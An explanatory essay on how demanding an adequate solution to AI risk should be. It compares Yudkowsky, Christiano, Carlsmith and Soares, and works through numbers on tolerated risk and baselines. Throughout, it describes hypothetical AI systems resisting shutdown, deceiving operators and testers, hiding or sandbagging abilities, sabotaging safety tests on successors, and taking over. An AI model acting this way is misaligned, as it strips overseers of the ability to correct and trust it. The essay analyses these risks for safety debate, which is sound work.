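# How demanding should a proposed solution to AI risk have to be before it counts as adequate?

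## What does it mean for a solution to AI risk to be adequate?

A solution to AI risk is adequate when it is good enough to act on, for instance by allowing a company to release a system or a government to stop asking for further safeguards. That judgement depends on how well the solution works and how well it has to work. Researchers argue at length about how well particular proposals work but much less often state how well a proposal would have to work, so two of them can read the same plan, reach opposite verdicts and never find out why. An *adequacy standard* is the whole test that a proposal must pass, and most of the confusion comes from leaving parts of it unstated.

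Many of the proposals concern *alignment*, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment differs from control. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out, but people might also control an unaligned system with sufficient safety measures. It is disputed whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system.

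The dispute matters most for *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, though CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes researchers who think one is near. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a superintelligence as vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where being better is possible (which excludes tic-tac-toe), but not necessarily as capable as a machine could ever be. Making the weakest such system safe is a smaller task than making every stronger one safe too.

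An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate kinds of existential catastrophe.

The usual argument for AI risk is that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. An advanced AI agent might therefore have a reason to resist shutdown or mislead its operators, whatever its goal. Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in such ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. In the extreme case, which he calls loss of control, rogue AIs hold most of the power in the world, and people have either lost their say in events or been killed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how the problem could grow from one generation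 of systems to the next. If companies hand AI research over to misaligned agents, those agents could sabotage the tests on their successors, and each misaligned successor would be more capable than the last.

Many people are unconvinced of the danger. The optimists in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) expect companies and governments to fix problems as they emerge, as they have done with earlier doomsday scenarios, and note that even a very strong AI would need humans to build things in the physical world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who does take the danger seriously, told AFP in remarks carried by Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that the existential fear does not concern current systems. Both sides therefore have the problem of arguing about safeguards for machines that nobody can yet examine.

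### What people call a solution

The word "solution" can mean several different things, one of which is a training technique. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates this an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour, but warns that pushing too hard for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic.

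Sometimes a "solution" means a developer's whole plan. Several companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and which safeguards they will add if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Such a plan may include a dozen techniques, along with security rules and a procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

A proposed solution can also be a rule or treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race requires coordination across all the relevant companies and governments. Such an agreement would succeed if nobody built superintelligence, even though it would not align any AI. Carlsmith would call that "avoiding" the alignment problem. He reserves "solving" for the case where people build superintelligent agents, prevent loss of control and become able to gain the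 agents' main benefits safely.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that safety cases are common in other high-risk industries, where developers must show that risk falls below an acceptable threshold. A safety case covers one system in one setting, so even a sound one for a company's own model doesn't address what a less careful rival will do next year.

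So the objection "that won't solve the problem" is often true but irrelevant. A critic may correctly object that a training technique would not restrain a reckless competitor, but its inventor probably never offered it for that purpose. The objection is relevant if a company presents the technique as its whole answer to the risk.

### The four parts of a standard

An adequacy standard has to specify the **outcome** a proposal is supposed to secure. That outcome might be that nobody dies, that humans stay in charge, or that humans stay in charge and also get the cures and wealth a superintelligence could provide. Carlsmith distinguishes Safety from Benefits, since a proposal to build nothing can do very well on the first and fail completely on the second. He treats giving up some benefits for safety as a possible choice.

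The standard also needs a **tolerated chance of failure**, stated as a number or at least a rough size, because no serious engineering project can guarantee success. Safety engineers usually combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger required safeguards. These thresholds specify when a company should act, but not how much danger may remain afterwards.

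The **standard of proof** is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts a claim of safety. It is separate from the tolerated chance of failure. Suppose one developer claims a 1% chance of catastrophe based on a few encouraging tests, and another claims 2% based on years of independent checking. Someone with a lax standard of proof will prefer the 1% plan, while someone with a strict standard may not accept the 1% figure at all.

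The last part is the **alternative** with which the proposal is compared. In practice, people choose between a plan and whatever would happen without it. Anthropic, an AI developer, relied on this when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. According to the AFP report, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry as a whole would be less safe. Comparisons of this kind measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use very different ones. Some compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. If every company measures itself against models that are already risky, total risk can rise even though each comparison shows little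 added risk.

If a standard is missing a part, we can't use it to judge whether a solution is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a clear case in an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic promised to explain how it had reduced misalignment risks "to acceptable levels" for models able to do a good deal of AI research, but did not say what level was acceptable. Readers could all agree with that promise while assuming different levels. The paper also notes that the safeguards Anthropic required of itself depended partly on how other companies behaved. The policy therefore included a comparison with an alternative, but no tolerated chance of failure.

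### Same facts, different verdicts

Suppose a developer plans to train and release a very capable AI system. Everyone involved accepts that the plan carries a 10% chance of human extinction. They also accept that if the developer holds back, a careless rival will probably go ahead, with a 30% chance of extinction. Three advisers must judge whether the developer's plan is adequate.

Suppose a plan would leave a 10% chance of human extinction, and the likely alternative would leave a 30% chance. One adviser thinks any plan with less than a 50% chance of catastrophe is worth taking, so this one passes easily. A second borrows a standard from aviation, where US guidance limits the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The plan fails, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about one in a million per hour, roughly a thousand times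 the limit. A third asks only whether the plan is better than the likely alternative. It passes this test, and someone could prefer it for that reason while still finding the risk monstrous. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, compared with 2.4 billion at 30%.

The advisers now agree on the facts, so more research on the system would not bring them together. They disagree about how much risk is tolerable and whether the comparison with the rival should count. The comparative adviser's approval means only that the plan is less risky than the alternative. The plan would have passed that test with a 29% risk, and it would fail with a 10% risk if the real alternative were an enforceable pause carrying 2%.

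In the real debate, too, people can agree on the facts and disagree about whether a solution is adequate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book's central claim is that building superintelligence with current techniques causes catastrophe. The case for stopping development now by treaty depends on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it must come now. The book argues for these far less fully. A reader could accept everything the book says about the danger and still judge some other remedy adequate, or judge a treaty inadequate because governments would not keep it.

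Experts have not converged on the invented 10% figure, although numbers of that size are common. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if somebody develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). These statements concern different events over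 different periods, and none is an estimate of the risk of a particular plan. Anyone who uses one of these numbers in an adequacy standard first has to check that it measures the right outcome.

### If the 10% is a guess

The advisers' task was easier because they could take the 10% as given. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, recently called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while conceding that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific".

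Suppose the 10% is an average of two views about how hard alignment is. There is a nine-in-ten chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case the plan carries a 5% risk and the careless rival 25%. There is a one-in-ten chance that it is hard, in which case the risks are 55% and 75%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, but the tests now give different results.

| Test | On the averages (10% against 30%) | If alignment is fairly easy (5% against 25%) | If alignment is hard (55% against 75%) |
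|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Aviation limit | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Safer than the alternative | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The guesswork doesn't affect the result under the aviation bar, because the plan misses that bar by so much on either view. It does affect the result under the "under 50%" bar. The comparative test also seems unaffected, but only because the same difficulty was assumed to hurt the plan and the rival equally. Suppose the rival is instead a delay of some years, which carries a 9% risk if alignment is easy, since somebody reckless may get there first, and a 30% risk if it is hard, since researchers can use the time. With a 10% chance that alignment is hard, the delay's risk averages 11.1%, and the plan narrowly wins. With a 14% chance, the delay wins, and no one can claim to know that chance to within four percentage points.

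At this stage the standard of proof matters. An adviser who accepts a best estimate will approve the plan under the 50% bar. One who wants good evidence that the risk is under 50% has to ask what rules out the hard case, and may find that nothing does. If the evidence stays inconclusive, the *burden of proof* determines which side loses by default. Doubt about the number does not by itself favour going ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Russell's comparison with people who drive towards a cliff and trust that the fuel will run out first. The comparison is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't establish how much evidence about the remaining fuel would be enough.

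### A high bar, or a low bar that nothing reaches

Someone who rejects nearly every proposed solution to AI risk may think the standard for adequacy should be high, or may think the standard is low but no proposal meets it. People who hold these two positions tend to sound alike, and their opponents often accuse them all of demanding perfection.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues for a high bar: because the stakes are extreme, the developer should have to demonstrate that the risk is below an acceptable threshold. It concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, since developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can produce watertight safety cases for them. Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He doesn't require provable alignment, and would accept a powerful, useful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than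 a billion people. He rejects the available proposals because he thinks that, with current techniques, everyone would almost certainly die.

Both would reject the invented plan, but for different reasons. The defender of the high bar can accept the 10% estimate and still object that the risk is far too high. Yudkowsky would be delighted with a 10% risk but would not believe the estimate. This difference affects what could change their minds. Good evidence that a technique had cut the risk from 95% to 10% should persuade Yudkowsky but not the high-bar defender. An argument that people will die because of delay might persuade the high-bar defender to tolerate more risk, but it would do little to persuade someone who expects the plan to kill everyone.

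## What outcome does a solution have to secure?

Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, sets the least demanding outcome. In *AGI Ruin*, he asks for an AI that carries out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors," he writes, "you solved alignment." He doesn't require an AI that shares human values exactly, or certainty that nobody will die, and he doesn't care which method is used.

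Taken literally, this test is strange, because an AI that was certain to kill 900 million people would pass it. So would an AI with a 49% chance of killing everybody, or nearly four billion expected deaths. The test would also allow machines to rule the survivors forever, which is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition.

Yudkowsky is making a claim about where the difficulty is, not recommending any of this. He thinks nearly all the work is in getting from certain death to a real chance of survival, and that anyone who managed it could probably push the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 5%, because techniques that fail to meet one will also fail to meet the other. But he could be wrong. If developers reduced the risk to 40% fairly easily and then got stuck, the choice of threshold would matter a great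 deal.

The feat of engineering is the demanding part of his minimum, because he has a particular kind of feat in mind.

### Does a solution have to stop everyone else?

Yudkowsky argues that if the leading AI developer holds back, or builds only systems as weak and harmless as a sponge, someone less careful will eventually build a dangerous one. Powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

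Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AI for a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. An AI that could do anything like this could also kill everyone, so developers can't make it safe by keeping it weak. Yudkowsky thinks there are no weak pivotal acts, because if a gentle measure were enough, people could take it today without waiting for the AI.

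This argument claims both that somebody has to stop reckless developers and that one AI has to do it in one go. The first claim is hard to deny, because a company with a perfectly safe model hasn't saved anyone if a rival's model kills them a year later. The second is much weaker. Yudkowsky himself allows that a severe worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit, and the treaty he and Soares now argue for is meant to stop everyone without using an AI.

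In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano disputes the second claim. He argues that aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively. The risk could fall substantially even if none of these contributions were decisive.

Christiano also objects to the politics of pivotal acts. He argues that a company with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Someone would have to be extremely confident that ordinary policy will fail to prefer that route to influencing policy. Christiano concedes that winning such restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks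 it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks it is that humanity survives at all.

Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, but some arithmetic can test his claim that no single act has to end the danger. Suppose reckless developers create a 10% risk of catastrophe every year, which compounds to 65% over ten years. If five separate contributions each cut the annual risk by a fifth, it drops to about 3.3%, and the ten-year risk drops to 28%. No single contribution is pivotal, but together they more than halve the ten-year risk. If the annual risk then stays at 3.3%, however, the chance of catastrophe within fifty years is still 81%. Small contributions are therefore a solution only if more keep following, or if they allow time for something that ends the danger. Christiano is right that no single act has to end it, but the contributions together eventually have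 to, which is Yudkowsky's underlying demand.

### Safe access to the benefits

Carlsmith requires much more for people. His definition of solving the alignment problem requires that they both keep control and gain safe access to the benefits of AI, so an outcome where a few people survive under machine rule would count as a failure.

But Carlsmith requires less than Yudkowsky where other developers are concerned. The problem can count as solved in his sense even if disaster soon follows because a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere, or because the careful developer has too little power to restrain the careless ones. Carlsmith says that solving the problem in this sense is far from enough. So neither outcome is strictly more demanding than the other. A developer could meet Carlsmith's definition but fail Yudkowsky's test because it can't stop its rivals, or pass Yudkowsky's test but fail Carlsmith's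 definition because its AI did one enormous job and was too dangerous to use for anything else.

Carlsmith's definition requires only that people gain "access" to the benefits of AI, even if they never realise them. Carlsmith explained this to a reader who asked whether alignment would remain unsolved if AIs tried to help their users but misuse or failed coordination wasted the benefits. The AI doesn't have to share anyone's values either, as long as people can safely get it to do its best work. If they could use it safely only for mathematics, say, or only in very tight confinement, Carlsmith would say that they had "handled" the problem without solving it.

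Requiring a solution to secure the benefits of AI as well as safety makes it harder to achieve. To be useful for many things, an AI needs more freedom to act, and it has to be safe in all the situations this opens up. But while people can't try again after a takeover, Carlsmith notes that once they have secured safety, they can often fail to get the benefits, learn from the failure and try again.

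Carlsmith thinks several stricter outcomes are unnecessary. One is a method that would keep even the most powerful possible AI safe. People with one safe superintelligence could ask it to help make the next one safe, and if it couldn't find a way, they would hardly have done better alone. Another is making safety so easy that a cautious developer could keep pace with an extremely reckless one. For Carlsmith, the extra burden of safety, often called the *alignment tax*, only has to be low enough to prevent loss of control given the competitors who actually exist. He is also wary of demanding permanent security, because it would mean trying to control the future too tightly.

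### An AI trusted with unlimited power

Some writing on alignment has aimed much higher, at an AI so well designed that people could give it unlimited power and never need to correct it. Yudkowsky calls such a system a *sovereign*. The case for aiming at one starts from the worry that a superintelligence would resist correction and shutdown, and would then pursue its long-term goals as far as they can go. Goals that are nearly right can have terrible results when pursued that far. For instance, an AI that wanted people to report being happy might do best by taking control of the reports. So the goals have to be exactly right from the start.

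Carlsmith rejects this standard mainly because he thinks an AI that deserves so much trust may be notably harder to build than one that safely follows instructions. He also doesn't accept that people must give up on correcting the AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he grants much of the rest of the argument, including that current techniques probably won't produce exactly the right goals and that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong ones would leave a world with almost nothing of value. He concludes that nobody should use those techniques to build a sovereign, and that developers should instead aim for something closer to a *corrigible* AI, which follows instructions and doesn't go rogue even though its values are imperfect.

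Such an AI would be safe mostly because it refused to do certain things, such as deceiving its operators or escaping from their computers. It wouldn't need to want the distant future humans want. Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error, and compares it with image recognition. Image models seem to classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and doctored images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for real use. Similarly, an AI has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but doesn't have to behave well in every imaginable situation.

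The comparison is limited because a capable agent with goals of its own might well look for a harmful plan that its scruples happen to permit. An image model doesn't look for the doctored picture that will fool it. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power. His argument shows that nobody needs a sovereign if a corrigible AI is possible, but it leaves open whether one is possible.

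Carlsmith disagrees with the pessimists on that second question. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better target for now, but expect attempts to build it to fail. So it is a mistake to say they reject every proposal because they are holding out for an AI with perfect values.

Carlsmith also doubts that a sovereign would be clearly ideal even if someone could build it. People would have handed the world to a benevolent dictator, with no way to take it back if they changed their minds.

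### When obedience isn't enough

An AI that follows instructions can still do terrible things for the wrong person. An AI that tries to destroy the world because a doomsday cult built it to do so hasn't gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense, because its designers intended that behaviour. The same goes for an AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders. The alignment problem could count as solved even if a totalitarian regime had full access to the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that a victory on alignment can still be bad overall. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher who also favours a narrow definition of alignment, has listed misuse, inequality and global instability among the problems that would remain even with perfect alignment techniques.

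This is a reasonable definition of alignment but a poor definition of an adequate solution to AI risk. If a cult uses an obedient AI to kill people, the victims are harmed as much as if a rogue AI had killed them. One might therefore also require a solution to prevent catastrophic misuse and to keep a few people from gaining overwhelming power.

Each of those two additions makes the other harder to achieve. The simplest way to keep the strongest systems away from the cult is to let very few people use them, but those people then have a great deal of power. If many people have access, the cult is more likely to be among them. A pivotal act would be an extreme version of the same tradeoff, since it would stop every reckless developer by giving one company the means to rule everybody. Anyone who demands both protections has to say how much misuse risk they would accept to spread power more widely.

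Even well-meaning people might use the power badly. In a comment comparing Christiano's and MIRI's positions as he then understood them, the cryptographer Wei Dai gave this as one of two reasons he was more pessimistic than either. To use enormous power well, people would have to work out what they really value, which depends on hard questions about consciousness and how to count the interests of people who may never exist. Philosophy mostly lacks checks like the experiments and proofs that help settle disputes in science and mathematics, so people's views tend to drift apart. Dai thought MIRI saw how much help humans would need but was too hopeful about providing it. Christiano's plans worried him because they left humans to think under time pressure while superintelligent AIs sent them possibly manipulative messages.

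Dai's other reason was competition. Christiano hoped to build aligned AIs that could match unaligned ones in efficiency, and MIRI hoped to beat them. Dai doubted that even matching them was likely. An AI that has to respect complicated human values has more parts to design, maintain and defend against attack than an AI with one simple goal.

One reply in the discussion that followed was that most of the philosophy can wait. If people keep secure control of their resources and can grow wiser without losing their values, they can answer some questions now and leave others for the next century. Dai answered that this is already a demanding condition. People would have to be able to solve all the important problems eventually, and would have to leave vast power unused until they knew how to use it safely. He seems right. Postponing the philosophy helps only if people can also postpone the irreversible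 decisions that depend on it, and in a race between developers they may not be able to.

The moral status of AIs raises a similar problem. Carlsmith thinks AIs' interests might well matter morally, in which case successfully controlling them could amount to forced labour on a vast scale. He acknowledges, with evident discomfort, that his definition of success doesn't exclude this outcome, but he sets the question aside because loss of control seems to him more urgent and harder to undo.

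The most ambitious outcome is a future that goes about as well as it could. Soares argues that if humanity aligned a superintelligence with its ideal values, meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, the future would be sure to realise at least 95% of its potential value. That may be true, but companies have little reason to build such a system. They can sell an AI that writes good code and easily check whether the code works. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI is promoting justice, and far fewer customers would pay for an AI that does. A solution that had to guarantee a flourishing future would also have to settle what flourishing is, which people have long disagreed about.

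### Can a lower outcome be a stage?

Carlsmith answers these wider demands by saying that "it is not for us to solve the whole future". He wants people to reach a point where they can get safe, superintelligent help with the rest, including designing later AIs, restraining incautious developers and working through difficult ethical questions. As his series goes on, he puts more weight on an even earlier stage, a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to transform safety work but can't take over the world, given the precautions in place. He thinks it is especially important to slow down at this stage, because AI labour will also be speeding up the development of more capable AIs, and safety work has to outpace or restrain that development.

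Christiano likewise expects AIs to be very useful before they are catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, because it isn't obvious why AIs would solve alignment if humans can't.

AI help with safety research is useful only if people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check. The AIs must also not sabotage the work, and must be willing to keep their successors safe. Each more capable generation will then face new situations that nobody can safely test beforehand, although Carlsmith points out that one success provides evidence about the method and a capable AI to help with the next generation.

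The AIs might also report that they can't make the next generation safe. That report would be useful only to developers who can stop. A plan that relies on stages therefore needs a way to halt development between them, and Carlsmith sees no clear sign that the world will have one in time.

Some modest outcomes could never be a step towards a better one. The survival of a few people under permanent machine rule might technically meet Yudkowsky's minimum, but nobody could build anything better from there. A company that ruled the world after a pivotal act might prevent every rogue AI but also prevent anyone from correcting the company's moral mistakes. A pause delivers few of the benefits of superintelligence but leaves people free to pursue them later, for as long as the pause holds. Anyone who settles for a modest outcome at first should therefore also require that people can still correct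 their mistakes afterwards. This condition is far less demanding than requiring a flourishing future now, and it excludes some disasters that would pass a test based only on the number of survivors.

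## Are the strictest critics right to reject almost every proposal?

Yudkowsky thinks no existing proposal comes near meeting even his low minimum. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that reliably work. He also thinks people could work out those methods themselves if they had a century and unlimited failed attempts, but he doesn't expect them to have either.

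Yudkowsky's case has four main premises. Christiano answered each in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and the debate since then has mostly followed the arguments the two made in 2022.

### 1. Failure on the first critical try is final

The *first critical try* is the first use of a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it is misaligned. Engineers normally learn a lot from failures, but if the first such system is misaligned and kills everyone, nobody will be left to build a better one. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this. He compares alignment researchers to bright young scientists who ignore the warnings of their field's weary veterans, watch their theories collapse, and become weary veterans themselves. That process works well enough in other fields because people survive to learn from their mistakes. Alignment researchers may not, so he thinks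 they should adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance.

An AI doesn't have to be superhuman at everything for its use to count as critical. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design dangerous molecular machinery and pay somebody to put the ingredients together, and one that can break into enough computers to build a smarter successor.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers can, for example, build toy models of alignment failures, or set standards for understanding an AI's internal workings and see whether they meet them. Christiano thinks the lack of a second try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, because nothing forces a company to do this work before it builds something dangerous.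 He doesn't think it makes the scientific problem nearly as much harder.

The accusation is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky himself says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Both men therefore accept that there is a first critical try and that people can learn from weaker systems before it. They disagree about how much of that learning will still hold for a much stronger system.

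### 2. Training at safe levels has to carry over to dangerous ones

Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to do much harm, because they can't let a dangerous one kill people and then correct it. The good behaviour it learns then has to last as it becomes stronger. Yudkowsky expects the AI's abilities to carry over but not its good behaviour. He argues that false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which help correct them, but nothing similar corrects bad goals. For example, one AI might learn to help its trainers and another to win their approval. If both behave identically throughout training, the trainers can't reward one over the other.

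His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving descendants, and for a long time human desires served that end fairly well. Then people became much more intelligent and, very quickly by evolutionary standards, invented contraception. Their abilities still worked in situations as unfamiliar as a Moon landing, but their desires no longer matched what evolution had selected for.

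Yudkowsky is also doubtful about corrigible AI, because nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. He compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching a machine that is good at arithmetic that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The machine might learn the exception for the sums it practised, but would probably drop it when given new ones. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown.

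Christiano replies that developers keep training AIs as they gradually become more capable, so good behaviour only has to carry over to a slightly stronger system each time, rather than across the whole leap at once. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible would quite likely be both, at least across the range of behaviour we see today. He isn't persuaded by MIRI's failure to find its formula either, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

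The breeding analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution settles the matter, but breeders start with animals that are already fairly friendly, and nobody has a friendly superintelligence to breed from. A breeder can also see whether a dog bites, while an AI might behave well only because it detects that somebody is checking. Gradual training is therefore safe only to the extent that developers can notice when something has started to go wrong.

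### 3. Some problems appear only at dangerous levels

Yudkowsky thinks developers often won't notice. An AI can't seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding, so a test on a weaker AI can only imitate that situation. He expects training against the imitation to produce patches that a superintelligence would break through. An AI clever enough to mislead its testers could also misrepresent how clever it is.

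He also guesses, roughly, that around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have begun to deceive people. Deception is itself a problem that appears at some level of ability, and someone who knew nothing else might guess that about half of the others appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but to succeed they would have to predict all the really dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked outside the laboratory.

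Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance too, and that the order of the problems matters less than Yudkowsky suggests. If researchers fail to solve deception, everybody dies and the later problems make no difference, but if they solve it, they can study the later problems in systems that no longer hide them. He also doubts that AIs could conceal their abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back.

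Training of this kind might not catch an AI that performs well on tasks where developers have plenty of data to score it but deliberately fails at a task where they have little.

A clean result in safe tests is stronger evidence that a training method will hold up in a dangerous system if methods that would fail there usually show signs of trouble earlier. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of holding up. If every method that is going to fail looks fine in safe tests, a clean result leaves the chance at 50%. If half of the bad methods show some early sign of trouble, a clean result raises the chance to 67%, and if nine in ten do, it rises to 91%. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, so two people can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the same test results are.

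### 4. Competitors limit the time

With enough time, people might overcome the other difficulties, but Yudkowsky expects careless developers to catch up first, so he thinks even very good warning signs have limited value. Suppose researchers look inside a model and discover that it is planning to kill everyone. Its developer can refuse to run it, but nobody learns from the discovery how to build a safe one, and a rival may run something similar two years later.

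Christiano answers that he expects AIs to help researchers get more done in the time available. He thinks people could judge that help because, in nearly every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky thinks checking will fail where it matters most. He argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that area, and its plan won't be powerful enough to save them.

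He goes too far here, because people can check a mathematical proof they could never have found. Predictions about systems that don't exist yet are much harder to check, though. Researchers may also find it easier to score an AI's progress at making other AIs more capable than its progress at making them safe, in which case AI would help more with capabilities than with safety.

Yudkowsky also complains that nobody has a real plan. Christiano doesn't think that worlds that survive have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants. People usually solve technical problems by trying something and fixing what goes wrong. But Christiano admits that no current alignment plan is very likely to work without many changes, and that a clearer plan would help a lot if the problem turned out to be severe and emerged quickly. The lack of a plan is therefore much more worrying for someone who expects little time to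 improvise.

### How much Christiano concedes

Christiano also considers the risk serious. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He thinks the world could become unrecognisable within years, or even months, of AI starting to have a large impact. He doesn't expect a clear warning that would make everyone take the danger seriously, and says he became less confident after Covid that humanity would rise to the challenge.

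He also shares much of Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field. He says many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers choose problems they can solve. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

Christiano mostly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. He thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but draws conclusions far stronger than his arguments support. Christiano is a more useful critic than someone who finds the whole subject silly, because he accepts most of the alarming premises and still doesn't think failure is nearly certain.

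### Does a plan address the hard bits?

Soares asks of each research proposal whether it would help with the "hard bits" of the alignment challenge if it succeeded on its own terms, and this test explains why so many proposals disappoint him. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that working out how to aim a powerful AI at anything looks harder to him than working out where to aim it. The hard bit he worries about most is the *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work across a wide range of new problems while its alignment fails to keep up.

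To show how little people know about aiming an AI, Soares imagines one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, and this AI wouldn't even need to accept correction. He still thinks nobody knows how to build it. Developers could train an AI to make diamonds in many settings, but he expects it to do something else after the sharp left turn.

One proposal, which Soares associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares objects that truth is a harder target than diamond. Developers would have to decide, for instance, which simplifications count as manipulation. They would also have to keep the AI truthful through the sharp left turn, which is the problem that worries Soares. The proposal fails the test because it assumes they can do this without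 explaining how.

Eric Drexler, who writes about advanced technology, would rather avoid building one powerful agent. Developers would instead create many separate AI services, each helping with part of a large task and none pursuing goals of its own. Soares expects these services to be too weak to matter, unless one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expects someone else's unrestricted AI to end the world before the services can save it. He thinks it is worth trying to get around the hard problem this way, but he doesn't count that as solving it.

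Soares is keener on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, and wants more people to work on it. But he thinks it could solve the hard problem only if it succeeded wildly. The tools would have to keep working after the sharp left turn, on an AI that happened to be easy to aim, and reveal enough for people to aim it. He doubts that all this will happen, and thinks most interpretability researchers are pursuing easier goals.

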